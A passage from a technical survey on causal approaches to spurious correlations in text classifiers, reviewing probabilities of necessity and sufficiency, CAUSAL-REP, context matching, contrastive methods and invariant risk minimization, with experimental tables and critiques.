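| *Casablanca* | 62.7% | 41.5% | 21 points | 0 |

Ordinary training on the title alone would give it a positive weight. Comparing reviews of the same film removes the title's apparent effect, because the choice of film linked the title to praise.

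The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, which Joshi and colleagues used to compare negation with a director's name, describe such effects more finely. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined them formally. For a positive label they are:

- probability of necessity (PN) = P(Y(0) = negative | word present, label positive)
- probability of sufficiency (PS) = P(Y(1) = positive | word absent, label negative)

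The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the chance that a given text would be positive with the word and negative without it. Let p1 and p0 be the chances of a positive label with and without the word, other things equal. If adding the word never makes a positive text negative, an assumption called monotonicity, then PNS = p1 − p0, PN = (p1 − p0)/p1 and PS = (p1 − p0)/(1 − p0). These are 0.60, 0.67 and 0.86 for *wonderful*, and all zero for the title.

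### CAUSAL-REP

In *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, Wang and Jordan (2022) apply these quantities to learned features. Their method, CAUSAL-REP, turns a text X into a short list of features f(X), each of which may combine many words. A feature is non-spurious if it has high sufficiency, meaning that adding it to a text would produce the label, and efficient if it has high necessity, meaning that removing it would remove the label. In their image example, grass is spurious for the label "dog", and "dog face plus four legs" is inefficient because a dog that loses a leg is still a dog.

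Data alone can't reveal PNS, so CAUSAL-REP maximizes a lower bound on it:

PNS ≥ P(Y = y | do(Z = z)) − P(Y = y | do(Z ≠ z))

Here Z is the feature, z its observed value and y the observed label. The bound is exact under monotonicity. The full objective is:

maximize over f: Σ_j log B_j(f) + λ·R(f)

R(f) = average over j of log(1 − R²_j) − α‖W‖²

B_j is the product, over all training examples, of the lower bound for feature j with the other features held fixed. R²_j is the share of feature j's variance explained by a hidden variable C, and W contains the parameters of f.

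C is a common cause of the words, like the choice of film in the example. It is easy to mistake it for a confounder of text and label, but Wang and Jordan assume that no such confounder exists. Their graph is C → words → label, on the grounds that annotators read the text and decide the label from it alone. C matters because changing one feature should leave the rest of the text as it would normally be for that kind of text. The calculation therefore compares texts with the same C and averages over the values of C:

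P(Y | do(f(X) = z)) = Σ_c P(Y | f(X) = z, C = c) · P(C = c)

C is unobserved, so CAUSAL-REP estimates it with a factor model, which explains the correlations among many variables through a few hidden ones. For text, Wang and Jordan use probabilistic principal component analysis, which gives each review a few hidden numbers and models each word count as a weighted sum of them plus independent noise. CAUSAL-REP then uses the estimates of these hidden numbers in place of C.

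Three conditions must hold for this to work. First, the words of a text must determine C almost exactly, which is more plausible with thousands of words and a handful of hidden factors. Second, the words used by the features must still vary once C is known, a condition called positivity or overlap. If every review of *Casablanca* named the film and no other review did, reviews of the same film would never differ in whether they contained the title, and nobody could estimate the title's effect. Third, the words used by the features must occur in every combination of values, so that none is predictable from the others.

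The first two conditions are in tension because the text as a whole must reveal C but the features must not. Only features that depend on a few words can satisfy both, and the penalty R(f) favours such features. Its first term penalizes any feature that C predicts well, even a genuine sentiment word, and its second keeps the parameters small. If a genuine and a spurious feature always occur together, CAUSAL-REP discards both.

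After choosing the features, CAUSAL-REP fits an ordinary classifier to them and leaves C out, because the relation between C and the label may not hold in other data.

### Review experiments against logistic regression

Wang and Jordan tested CAUSAL-REP on reviews from Amazon, Tripadvisor and Yelp, with four or five stars counted as positive and one or two as negative. They randomly added the words *as*, *also*, *am* and *an* to positive training reviews, which produced a correlation of about 0.9 with the label. CAUSAL-REP's accuracy was about the same on test sets with and without the added words, while logistic regression did well with them and much worse without them. On all three sites the added words were among those with the largest logistic regression weights, while the words CAUSAL-REP ranked highest had more to do with the rating.

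The test suits the method in one respect. If each added word correlates with the label at 0.9, any two of them correlate with each other at 0.62 or more. A factor model can easily attribute such a group to one hidden factor, and the penalty then discourages features built from it. A single spurious word would probably be harder to detect.

The experiment also does not match the assumed graph, because predicting star ratings from reviews is anti-causal and the label determined which reviews received the added words. Its success is evidence that the penalty can work when the graph is wrong, but does not test the causal argument for the penalty.

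In a second experiment, Wang and Jordan added no words to the texts. They trained on three existing sentiment datasets and tested on both ordinary and counterfactual texts, using data associated with *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020). The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Logistic regression, ordinary texts | CAUSAL-REP, ordinary texts | Logistic regression, counterfactual texts | CAUSAL-REP, counterfactual texts |
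|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-L | 66.9 | 64.5 | 59.1 | 64.2 |
| IMDB-S | 83.6 | 68.2 | 57.0 | 62.1 |
| Kindle | 85.0 | 61.8 | 46.8 | 57.2 |

CAUSAL-REP gained 5 to 10 points on counterfactual texts and lost 2 to 23 on ordinary ones. On Kindle reviews, it would be the better choice only if more than 69% of the texts were counterfactual. The threshold is 75% for IMDB-S and 32% for IMDB-L. The large losses on ordinary text suggest that the method removed useful sentiment words along with the spurious ones. Logistic regression on word counts is also a weak baseline compared with the pretrained encoders that were standard by 2022.

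### Matching words in similar contexts

A more direct way to estimate the missing label is to find a similar sentence that lacks the word. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, take up to five words on either side of a word, embed this context with BERT, and search the dataset for the closest context containing a different word. The estimated effect of word w is

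τ_w = (1/N) Σ (y_s − y_s*)

where the sum runs over the N sentences s that contain w, s* is the best match for s, and labels are +1 or −1. In film reviews, "under the direction of spielberg" matched "under the direction of kevin", and both sentences were positive, which suggests that *spielberg* has no effect. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" matched "it's rare to see a movie that", which came from a negative sentence. This counts in favour of *refreshing*, although whatever followed *that* in each review may have decided the labels.

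Wang and Culotta combine the estimated effect with measures of match quality, and train a second classifier on 200 to 300 words that people had marked as genuine or spurious. This word classifier scored between 0.66 and 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. For IMDB, the average similarity of the matches received a larger weight (1.3) than the estimated effect (0.8). Much of the method's success therefore comes from human labels and match quality, and less from the effect estimate. The word classifier can still transfer between datasets. When applied to Kindle reviews, it scored 0.70 after training on IMDB words, compared with 0.66 after training on Kindle words.

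They then removed the words most likely to be spurious from sentiment and toxicity classifiers. They were mainly interested in the minority of sentences where a spurious word points to the wrong label, such as a negative sentence containing *spielberg*. On these sentences, performance rose by up to 20 points for IMDB and 30 for Kindle on the same ranking measure, and accuracy rose by up to 20 points for toxic Wikipedia comments and 30 for toxic tweets. On review sentences where the spurious words point to the right label, performance fell by about 20 points. Those sentences are more common, so overall performance gradually declined. The minority sentences came from the same datasets as the training sentences, so the gains measure resistance to misleading words but don't show how accurate the classifiers would be on text from a new source.

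### When several words carry the sentiment

A single word may have little effect in a text that contains many other words suggesting the same label. In *CausalSent Interpretable Sentiment Classification with RieszNet*, Frees and Pollack (2025) estimated that the word *love* raises the probability that an IMDB review is positive by only 2.9%.

Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, measured this dilution in Kindle reviews. When the rest of the sentence had equal numbers of positive and negative words, a positive word had an average effect of 0.547. The effect fell to 0.459 when the rest had one more positive than negative word, 0.289 with two more and 0.239 with three more. The effect of negative words shrank similarly, from −0.493 to −0.207. A method that keeps only words above a fixed effect size would therefore drop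 some genuine sentiment words because they tend to appear in enthusiastic sentences.

Cheng and colleagues replace the average effect with PN and PS, using the monotonicity formulas given earlier. These are still the same effect divided by something, so it isn't obvious that they solve the problem. Two invented cases with effects close to the measured ones show what happens:

| Rest of the sentence | p0 | p1 | Effect | PN | PS |
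|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Strongly positive | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.80 |

PN falls about as much as the effect does. PS stays the same because it measures how often adding the word would turn a negative text positive, and fewer texts are negative without the word when the rest is already positive. If the remedy works, this is probably mostly because of PS, although Cheng and colleagues found the best accuracy when they weighted PN and PS equally.

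Their method first trains a classifier to find words strongly associated with each label. It ranks these words by a weighted sum of PN and PS and treats the top fraction as causal, with 20% giving the best results. It then trains the encoder with an added contrastive term. For "The salads at Carl are so disgusting", this term should pull the sentence's embedding towards a version with *Carl* masked and push it away from a version with *disgusting* masked. The paper's formula for the term has the signs reversed, but its diagram shows the intended direction.

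They trained on each of three sentiment datasets (Amazon food reviews, IMDB and SST-2) and tested on the other two. The table shows two average accuracies, one over the six transfers and one over the three tests on held-out data from the training dataset. TarNet, a neural network that estimates treatment effects, was on average the strongest of the other causal methods.

| Encoder | New dataset: ordinary training | New dataset: TarNet | New dataset: PN and PS | Same dataset: ordinary training | Same dataset: PN and PS |
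|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.7 | 82.2 | 83.1 | 91.7 | 93.2 |
| RoBERTa | 85.1 | 86.1 | 86.9 | 93.2 | 94.3 |
| ALBERT | 83.5 | 84.4 | 85.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 |

The OOD gain is about 2 points over ordinary training and about 1 point over TarNet. For RoBERTa, almost half of the total gain comes from one transfer, SST-2 to food reviews, where accuracy rose from 85.0% to 89.9%. Accuracy also rose on the training datasets, where dropping spurious words should help little or even hurt. Some of the benefit may therefore come from contrastive training in general. Running the same contrastive term with randomly chosen words would have tested this.

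Estimating a separate effect for every word works badly for rare words and can't handle new ones. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Text Embedding as Treatment*, train one estimator for all words instead. They cluster contexts by their embeddings, then train a network with several prediction heads for each cluster to estimate the effect of any word placed there. Because the treatment is the word's embedding rather than its presence or absence, the estimate for a rare word can draw on data from words with similar embeddings. They then use the estimates to weight words when training the sentiment classifier. They report improvements in both causal word identification and sentiment classification on public datasets. Sharing data between words is risky, though, because words with similar embeddings, such as two directors' names or *good* and *bad*, don't always affect the label in the same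 way.

### Dimensions and blocks of an embedding

The same idea can apply to the dimensions of an embedding. In *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, Zhou and Zhu (2024) first fine-tune BERT with a penalty that makes the final dimensions uncorrelated, then freeze everything except the last layer. They compute a PNS score for each dimension by setting its value to zero and measuring how the prediction changes. They then train the last layer with a loss that rewards high scores and gives more weight to types of example that the first model often got wrong.

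Worst-group accuracy improved on all four datasets, as the table shows. AFR is an earlier method that also retrains the last layer with more weight on badly predicted examples, but without the PNS scores.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | AFR | Zhou and Zhu |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 57.4 | 68.7 | 70.7 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 73.4 | 75.2 |
| Yelp reviews rewritten in two authors' styles | 85.0 | 85.4 | 88.7 |
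| Beer reviews with an irrelevant comment | 90.0 | 92.0 | 93.0 |

Reweighting without any causal score accounts for most of the gain on the first two datasets. On the Yelp data, adding the PNS term alone to ordinary training raised worst-group accuracy by 0.8 points, and making the dimensions uncorrelated raised it by 1.6. Zhou and Zhu ran each experiment once, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

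It is also doubtful that their score identifies causes. The label in the calculation is the model's own prediction, so a high score means that the model depends on a dimension. A dimension encoding negation could therefore score high even in a model that misuses negation. The lower bound they print also differs from Wang and Jordan's. It subtracts the probability that the prediction is wrong without the dimension, whereas the correct bound subtracts the probability that it is still right. If a prediction is certain and correct both with and without a dimension, PNS is 0 but the printed formula gives 1. Training on that formula would reward predictions that survive the loss of any one dimension, which may well help robustness, but for a different reason.

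Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, identify a more basic problem with scoring dimensions. A network can mix two properties, such as tone and topic, across two dimensions without changing its predictions, as in the earlier sum-and-difference example, so setting one dimension to zero disturbs both properties. A score for "dimension 5" therefore means little unless that dimension represents the same thing in every environment.

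Cheng and Li's own method scores blocks of an embedding. It tests necessity by replacing one block with the corresponding block from another example and checking whether the prediction becomes wrong. It tests sufficiency by keeping that block and replacing all the others. It then trains a new classifier on the few blocks that score well in every training environment. They tested this only on images. On handwritten digits, accuracy on four unseen kinds of distortion rose from 57.9% with ordinary training to about 88%, mostly because of digits with inverted brightness (9.8% to 85.4%). On PACS, a set of photos, sketches, cartoons and paintings, it rose from 83.5% to 91.4%. Their theorem assumes that some blocks already contain mainly causal information and the rest mainly spurious information, but achieving that separation is the hard part for text.

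### Can the effect of one word be separated from its context?

All the word-level methods give each word a score meant to apply across many contexts. This is reasonable for *wonderful*, which rarely makes a text more negative, but it fails for *not*. Suppose *not* appears equally often before *great* and before *disappointing*. Adding it makes the first phrase negative and the second positive, so its average effect is zero. A method that discards words with small effects would discard *not*, and the classifier could no longer distinguish "great" from "not great".

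Eisenstein constructs a simple grammar in which negation is statistically independent of the label, even though adding or removing it can reverse the sentiment. In the 2025 paper, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that *not*, *never* and *hardly* break the monotonicity assumption behind their formulas. Ordinary words can have the same problem. Wang and Culotta give the example of *joke*, which is positive when someone tells funny jokes and negative in "This movie is a joke".

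One response is to estimate a separate effect for each kind of context, as the clustering method does, but narrower contexts leave fewer sentences to compare. The phrase "the man who directed Jaws, Steven" is almost always followed by *Spielberg*, so the data contain few matching sentences without that word. Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, note that detailed text representations often violate positivity in this way and produce extreme propensity scores (estimates of how likely each text was to receive the treatment). Corrections that divide by these scores can let a few unusual texts determine the result.

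A rough description of a word's context, such as the five words on either side, keeps more sentences comparable but leaves out wording that may have decided the label. A description detailed enough to include that wording may leave almost no sentences to compare. More data eases this trade-off for common words but does little for rare ones. A word's effect is easiest to estimate when the word is common, appears in varied contexts and nearly always shifts the label in the same direction. Many sentiment words and insults meet these conditions, and all the word-level experiments here are on sentiment or toxicity. Far fewer words meet them in natural language inference, where almost any word can matter.

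## Training classifiers to be invariant across data sources

Estimating a word's effect requires many comparable sentences with and without that word. Another approach uses training data that records which environment, such as a website or hospital, each text came from. A feature that has the same relation to the label in every training environment will probably keep that relation in a new one, while a feature whose relation to the label varies is probably spurious. These methods don't need a list of spurious features, but they need environments in which the spurious associations differ.

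### Selecting variables by their stability

Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned this idea into a method, invariant causal prediction, in 2016. As Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) summarize it in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, the method assumes that each environment results from interventions on a causal graph. These interventions may change anything except how the label's direct causes produce it. A regression on exactly those causes should then work the same way in every environment. The method searches for these causes by fitting a regression on each subset of the variables in each environment and keeping the subsets whose errors have the same distribution across environments.

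Searching over subsets of variables suits a table with a few meaningful columns. The number of subsets doubles with every added variable, so 20 variables give about a million subsets and the 768 dimensions of a BERT embedding give more than 10^231. The main problem is that the causes of the label have to be among the columns. An embedding mixes them across its dimensions, so the right subset may not exist, however fast the search is.

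The test can also reject the right answer when one exists. In the earlier X1 → Y → X2 example, regressing Y on X1 gives an error variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the method discards X1. Regressing Y on X2 gives error variances of 0.95 and 0.98, which would be hard to tell apart in a small sample.

### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimization (IRM) to learn a suitable representation instead of choosing among existing columns. Let Φ be the part of the model that turns an input into a representation, w the final layer, and R_e(w∘Φ) their average error in environment e. IRM solves this problem:

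minimize over Φ and w: Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ)

subject to: in every training environment e, no other final layer on top of Φ has a lower error than w

For the usual loss functions, the constraint means that texts with the same representation have the same average label in every environment. If Φ encoded a hospital's boilerplate, the best final layer would differ between hospitals, and Φ would violate the constraint.

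Training for the worst environment instead of the average would not have this effect. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, minimizing the largest training error amounts to minimizing some weighted average of the environments' errors. In the X1 → Y → X2 example, minimizing any such average gives X2 a weight between 0.91 and 0.95.

IRM is hard to solve directly because it is a two-level optimization problem. Checking the constraint for a single Φ requires finding the best final layer in each environment, and Φ changes at every training step. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore derive an approximation called IRMv1.

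First, a penalty replaces the constraint, so the loss becomes Σ_e [R_e(w∘Φ) + λ·D_e], where D_e measures how far w is from being the best final layer in environment e. The squared distance between w and that best layer, though an obvious choice for D_e, can grow as Φ gets closer to removing the spurious variable. Suppose Φ outputs X1 and c·X2, where X2 is the spurious variable, and w gives these outputs weights of 1 and 0. Φ removes X2 only at c = 0, but as c shrinks toward 0, the best final layer needs a larger and larger weight on the second output to offset the small c, so the distance grows.

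The gradient of R_e with respect to w is a better measure. It is zero when w is the best final layer, and computing it doesn't require finding that layer. The table compares the two measures in the environment with σ² = 10, using half the squared error as the loss.

| c | Squared distance to the best layer | Squared gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
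| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training that followed the distance would increase c, away from the solution. The squared gradient falls smoothly to zero.

The gradient has a loophole, though. Dividing every output of Φ by 1,000 and multiplying w by 1,000 leaves all predictions unchanged but makes the squared gradient a million times smaller. Arjovsky and colleagues close it by fixing w. This costs nothing in principle, because Φ can absorb any change in w, and they show that for linear models a single fixed number, w = 1, is enough. Φ then outputs the prediction itself, and w is a dummy classifier that never changes. The result is IRMv1:

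minimize over Φ: Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ·(derivative of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²]

The derivative shows whether scaling every score slightly up or down would reduce the error in that environment. For the pooled regression in the X1 → Y → X2 example, it is +0.29 in one environment and −0.29 in the other, because the scores are slightly too large in the first and too small in the second. In ordinary training these derivatives cancel, but IRMv1 squares each one separately, so they don't. Only two linear rules in this example have a derivative of zero in both environments. One predicts Y from X1 alone. The other always predicts zero, and the error term rules it out.

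### The coloured-digits experiment

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on classifying images of handwritten digits. They labelled each image by whether its digit was 0–4 or 5–9, then flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a classifier using only the digit's shape had an expected accuracy of at most 75%. They then coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

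| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule based on shape | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1's accuracy came within about 6 percentage points of that of a model given images without colour, although nothing in its training identified colour as the feature to ignore. The task favours IRMv1 because label noise makes colour predict the label better than shape does in training, and the association between colour and label then reverses in testing.

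The comparison was also uneven. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the settings for IRMv1 came from a random search that used performance on the test environment, while the settings for ordinary training were arbitrary. When they repeated the experiment using squared error and 100 random settings for each method, IRMv1 still had clearly lower test error overall. But choosing among the IRMv1 models by their training objective, as someone without test data would have to, gave a model notably worse than always predicting zero.

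### The number of environments

Two environments were enough for coloured digits, but Arjovsky and colleagues could guarantee success only with many more. Their theorem, which they call pessimistic, covers linear models whose d inputs mix stable and unstable variables. It requires about d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments, where r is the number of independent dimensions that the representation keeps. With d = 768 and r = 100, that is 676 environments.

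Rosenfeld and colleagues asked how many environments IRM needs in a simple model of classification. The label is +1 or −1. Some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the averages and variances of d_e other, unstable features depend on the environment. The classifier is trained on a mixture of these features, with unlimited data from each of E environments. If the mixture is linear, IRM recovers the best invariant classifier when E is greater than d_e, apart from degenerate cases. When E is d_e or less and the environments' averages are linearly independent, IRM's best solution relies on the unstable features.

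With only two training sites, IRM can produce a classifier that relies on unstable features. For example, exclamation marks might go with positive reviews only on the first site, and emoji only on the second. Neither feature has a stable relation to the label, but if the two associations are equally strong, the sum of the features predicts the label in the same way on both sites and so satisfies the IRM constraint. The sum also lowers the training error, so training with IRM favors a classifier that uses it. That classifier would make errors on a third site where angry reviewers use more of both, but including the third site in training would rule out the sum.

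In general, IRM can combine the unstable features with weights p such that p·μ_e = kσ_e² in every environment e, where μ_e is the features' mean for positive labels and σ_e² is their variance. The best coefficient on that combination is then 2k in every environment. Finding p requires solving E equations, one per environment, for d_e unknown weights, which is possible when d_e ≥ E. Text from a handful of websites probably has far more unstable features than environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a classifier using *only* unstable features can satisfy the constraint and beat the best invariant classifier in each environment where this combined signal is stronger than the genuine one.

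Their other main result covers nonlinear mixtures, which describe text more realistically. They construct a classifier that ignores the unstable features on almost all training inputs but uses them, as an ordinarily trained classifier would, on any input unlike the training data. Its penalty is tiny because such inputs hardly ever occur in training. With 768 unstable features, one version of the construction differs from the invariant classifier on fewer than 4 in 100 billion training examples.

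The classifier fails on environments far from the training data. Suppose there are two training environments and all variances are 1. If a new environment's averages lie about 3.2 times as far from the training averages as a typical text lies from its own environment's average, the classifier behaves like an ordinarily trained one on about 98% of the new texts. If the unstable associations also reverse strongly enough, it misclassifies nearly all the new texts.

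This result shows that the objective allows such a classifier. It doesn't show that training would find it, and a real network might well learn something simpler. But it does mean that IRM has no guarantee on environments far from the training data, where it is supposed to help most, since ordinary training already does reasonably well on closer ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their theorems to several alternatives to IRM, including one that penalizes differences in error between environments.

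### Unstable predictors that IRMv1 accepts

The objections so far would apply even if someone could solve the two-level problem exactly, but Kamath and colleagues found a separate weakness in the step from IRM to IRMv1. They reduced each coloured digit to two values, shape and colour, each of which either matches the label or doesn't. In one version, shape is wrong 10% of the time in every environment, and colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. The table gives half the mean squared error, with unlimited data and a very large λ for IRMv1.

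| How often colour is wrong | Ordinary training | Exact IRM | IRMv1 | Always predicting 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (training) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 25% (training) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 90% (test) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than ordinary training does. When shape and colour are both positive, its output is 0.96, slightly above the true averages of 0.95 and 0.93 in the two training environments. When shape is positive and colour negative, its output is 0.29, below the true averages of 0.38 and 0.50. The overestimates and underestimates balance, so multiplying all outputs by one number wouldn't reduce the error in either environment, and the penalty is zero. Exact IRM rejects this predictor because it compares the averages for each output separately.

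Adding environments doesn't help if colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in all of them. Increasing λ doesn't help either, and in this case it moves the model steadily further from the invariant solution. This harms confidence but not accuracy, because all three trained predictors follow the shape and are right 90% of the time. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on real digit images with these proportions, IRMv1 had about the same test error as ordinary training, so it no longer had the advantage seen in the original experiment.

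IRM is also sensitive to sampling error. In a finite sample, even an invariant predictor has slightly different error patterns in each environment. Kamath and colleagues changed the proportions in a three-environment example by half a percentage point or less, as random sampling might. After that, only the predictor that always outputs zero satisfied the constraint exactly. IRMv1 still worked with a moderate λ, but at large values its solution abruptly changed to the zero predictor. So λ has to be large enough to discourage spurious features and small enough for the amount of data, and nobody has a principled way to choose it.

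### Replies to the theoretical objections

Kamath and colleagues note that the nonlinear construction depends on environments that barely overlap. The classifier can then memorize what the training environments look like and treat everything else differently. Ahuja, Wang and others argued in 2021 that IRM can have an advantage over ordinary training only if the environments overlap significantly. Film reviews from two similar websites might meet this condition, but legal documents and Twitter posts probably would not.

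The number of training environments matters less when environments differ in only a few respects. Kamath and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, and the distribution varies smoothly enough with a few parameters, exact IRM can use almost any two training environments to identify the predictors that are invariant across all environments. Coloured digits fit this description because only the reliability of the colour varies. The corresponding result for IRMv1 is much weaker because it requires infinitely many training environments.

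Ahuja and colleagues (2021) instead changed the objective, combining IRM with an information bottleneck that favors representations containing less information about the input. This can remove an unstable feature that the invariance penalty alone would allow. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as providing guarantees for classification under more specific assumptions. The added term can't solve every case, because the model may still keep an unstable feature that lowers the training error enough to offset the penalty. It is unclear how well the theory applies to modern language encoders.

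### Natural language inference with fine-tuned BERT

In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) moved from an artificial language to real sentence pairs in three steps. In the artificial language, the premise is a single letter, and it entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis starts with the same letter. They flipped some training labels and added a second letter to the hypothesis. This letter agreed with the label in 80% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other, and they reversed this correlation at test time. Ordinary training got 0% of the test examples right and IRM got 100%.

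In the second step, Dranker and colleagues used SNLI and a fine-tuned BERT. They put one of three artificial markers before each hypothesis. The marker agreed with the label in 70% of examples in one environment and 90% in the other.

| How often the marker is right at test time | BERT trained without markers | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90.0% | 93.5% | 92.3% |
| 33% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 87.2% |
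| 0% | 88.9% | 79.2% | 83.5% |

IRM gained 4.3 points when the marker was always wrong, but was still 5.4 points below the model trained without markers. Ordinary training also did far better here than on coloured digits. BERT can label about 90% of SNLI correctly from the sentences, while the marker is right only 80% of the time, so relying on the marker helped it less.

For the third step, Dranker and colleagues used associations already present in the data. They trained a model on the suspected spurious feature alone, such as the hypothesis without its premise. Examples where this model was confident and right went into an "aligned" group, and examples where it was confident and wrong went into a "misaligned" group. They then built two training environments from these examples, one with 70% aligned and the other with 90%. This method requires knowing the spurious feature in advance, so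 it loses one of IRM's advantages.

| Test examples | SNLI, hypothesis clues: ordinary | SNLI: IRM | MultiNLI, shared words: ordinary | MultiNLI: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 97.4 | 91.4 | 96.7 | 95.4 |
| No clear clue | 84.5 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 83.8 |
| Misaligned | 62.6 | 65.1 | 62.7 | 64.1 |

The SNLI columns give accuracy and the MultiNLI columns give the F1 score, averaged over two classes. On the misaligned examples, IRM gained 2.5 points on SNLI and 1.5 on MultiNLI, but it lost points on all the others. On SNLI, IRM would be the better choice for examples with a clear clue only if more than about 70% of them were misaligned. The MultiNLI gain is also smaller than the variation between runs, since IRM's score on misaligned examples had a standard deviation of 3.9 points. Some misaligned examples may be hard in themselves, since human annotators on SNLI disagreed about them more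 often than about the rest.

IRM's gains did not extend to test sets from other sources. On HANS, which tests for reliance on shared words, IRM did worse than ordinary training. On the premises that Kaushik and colleagues had workers revise, the two methods performed equally. IRM reduced reliance only on the one association that varied between the training environments.

Dranker and colleagues found three conditions that favour IRM: the spurious feature appears in many examples, it strongly predicts the label, and there is a lot of training data. For the naturally occurring associations, ordinary training did better when data was scarce. When the spurious feature was shared words, IRM did better only at the largest dataset size they tried. Some IRM runs on the smaller datasets fell to roughly chance accuracy even on training data, so a user could detect that failure without any OOD examples.

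### Three kinds of spurious feature with a frozen encoder

Grunenwald and colleagues obtained much larger gains. To test whether IRM's success depends on how the spurious association arises, they created the association in three ways for each of three tasks: predicting whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, sorting AG News articles into four topics, and telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions.

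- **The label produces the feature.** They flipped 20% of the training labels, then inserted a word tied to the label before common words such as *the* and *of*. For book reviews the words were *moon* and *sun*. The inserted word matched the label in 70% of texts in one environment and 90% in the other.
- **A confounder affects both.** A hidden variable changed some of the labels and also determined which word went into the text. The word misreported the hidden variable 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other.
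- **Selection links the two.** They inserted nothing and instead chose which texts to keep, so that star rating (for reviews) or length (for articles and plots) fitted the label in 70% and 90% of cases. Romances, for example, tended to have long descriptions and thrillers short ones.

In every OOD test, they reversed the association completely. Both methods used embeddings from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and trained only a final linear layer on top of them. The table gives accuracy in percent.

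| Task and mechanism | In-distribution: ordinary | In-distribution: IRM | OOD: ordinary | OOD: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, label | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| Reviews, confounder | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 |
| Reviews, selection | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 |
| News, label | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| News, confounder | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 |
| News, selection | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
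| Plots, label | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| Plots, confounder | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Plots, selection | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

IRM improved OOD accuracy by 6.9 to 58.1 points and reduced in-distribution accuracy by 2.2 to 11.7 points. A complete reversal is the most favourable test for a method that ignores the feature. If new data were a mixture of the two test sets, IRM would start to do better once reversed texts made up a share of the data ranging from about 4% (plots, label) to 36% (news, selection).

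The results for confounding are less secure than the others. To choose λ, Grunenwald and colleagues ran a separate comparison of four values at several levels of label noise. In those runs, ordinary training had higher OOD accuracy under confounding than IRM for every task, noise level and λ. On news with 20% label noise, ordinary training scored 81.4% and the best IRM setting scored 78.3%. The paper nevertheless describes IRM as consistently better and doesn't explain the conflict. The researchers also chose λ = 100 because it gave good OOD accuracy, which a user facing an unknown shift could not measure.

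Label noise accounts for much of IRM's advantage on news articles. When the label determined the inserted word and the training labels were clean, ordinary training scored 80.7% on the OOD test and IRM with λ = 100 scored 73.3%. With 20% of the labels flipped, ordinary training fell to 41.0% and IRM scored 80.2%. This fits the SNLI result, where BERT could learn more from the sentences than from the markers and IRM helped little. On reviews and plots, IRM scored higher even with clean labels, presumably because those labels are harder to predict from the text.

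The environments also have to differ. When they were identical, the data contained no information about which association was unstable, and IRM gave the same result as ordinary training. A small difference was often enough for IRM to help, and the benefit tended to grow with the difference.

Causal direction made no obvious difference, although the plot task is anti-causal. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the proportions of thrillers and romances equal in all environments. If the proportions had varied, P(label | text) would have changed even for genuine features, and the IRM constraint would have conflicted with the best prediction in each environment. IRM has a similar limit under confounding. It can still work if the inserted word becomes a less reliable sign of the hidden variable, but it fails if that variable's effect on the label changes, because no stable relation remains.

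### Gender in biographies and actors' names in reviews

Inserted words such as *moon* are easy to control but unlike most spurious features in real text. Grunenwald and colleagues therefore also used Bias in Bios, a collection of about 397,000 short biographies. They chose ten pairs of professions, each with one mostly male and one mostly female profession in the data, and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. In the training environments, 99% and 80% of people had the usual gender for their profession, while in the test set nobody did. They also flipped 25% of the training labels, because otherwise the professional vocabulary alone would have made the task too easy for gender to matter.

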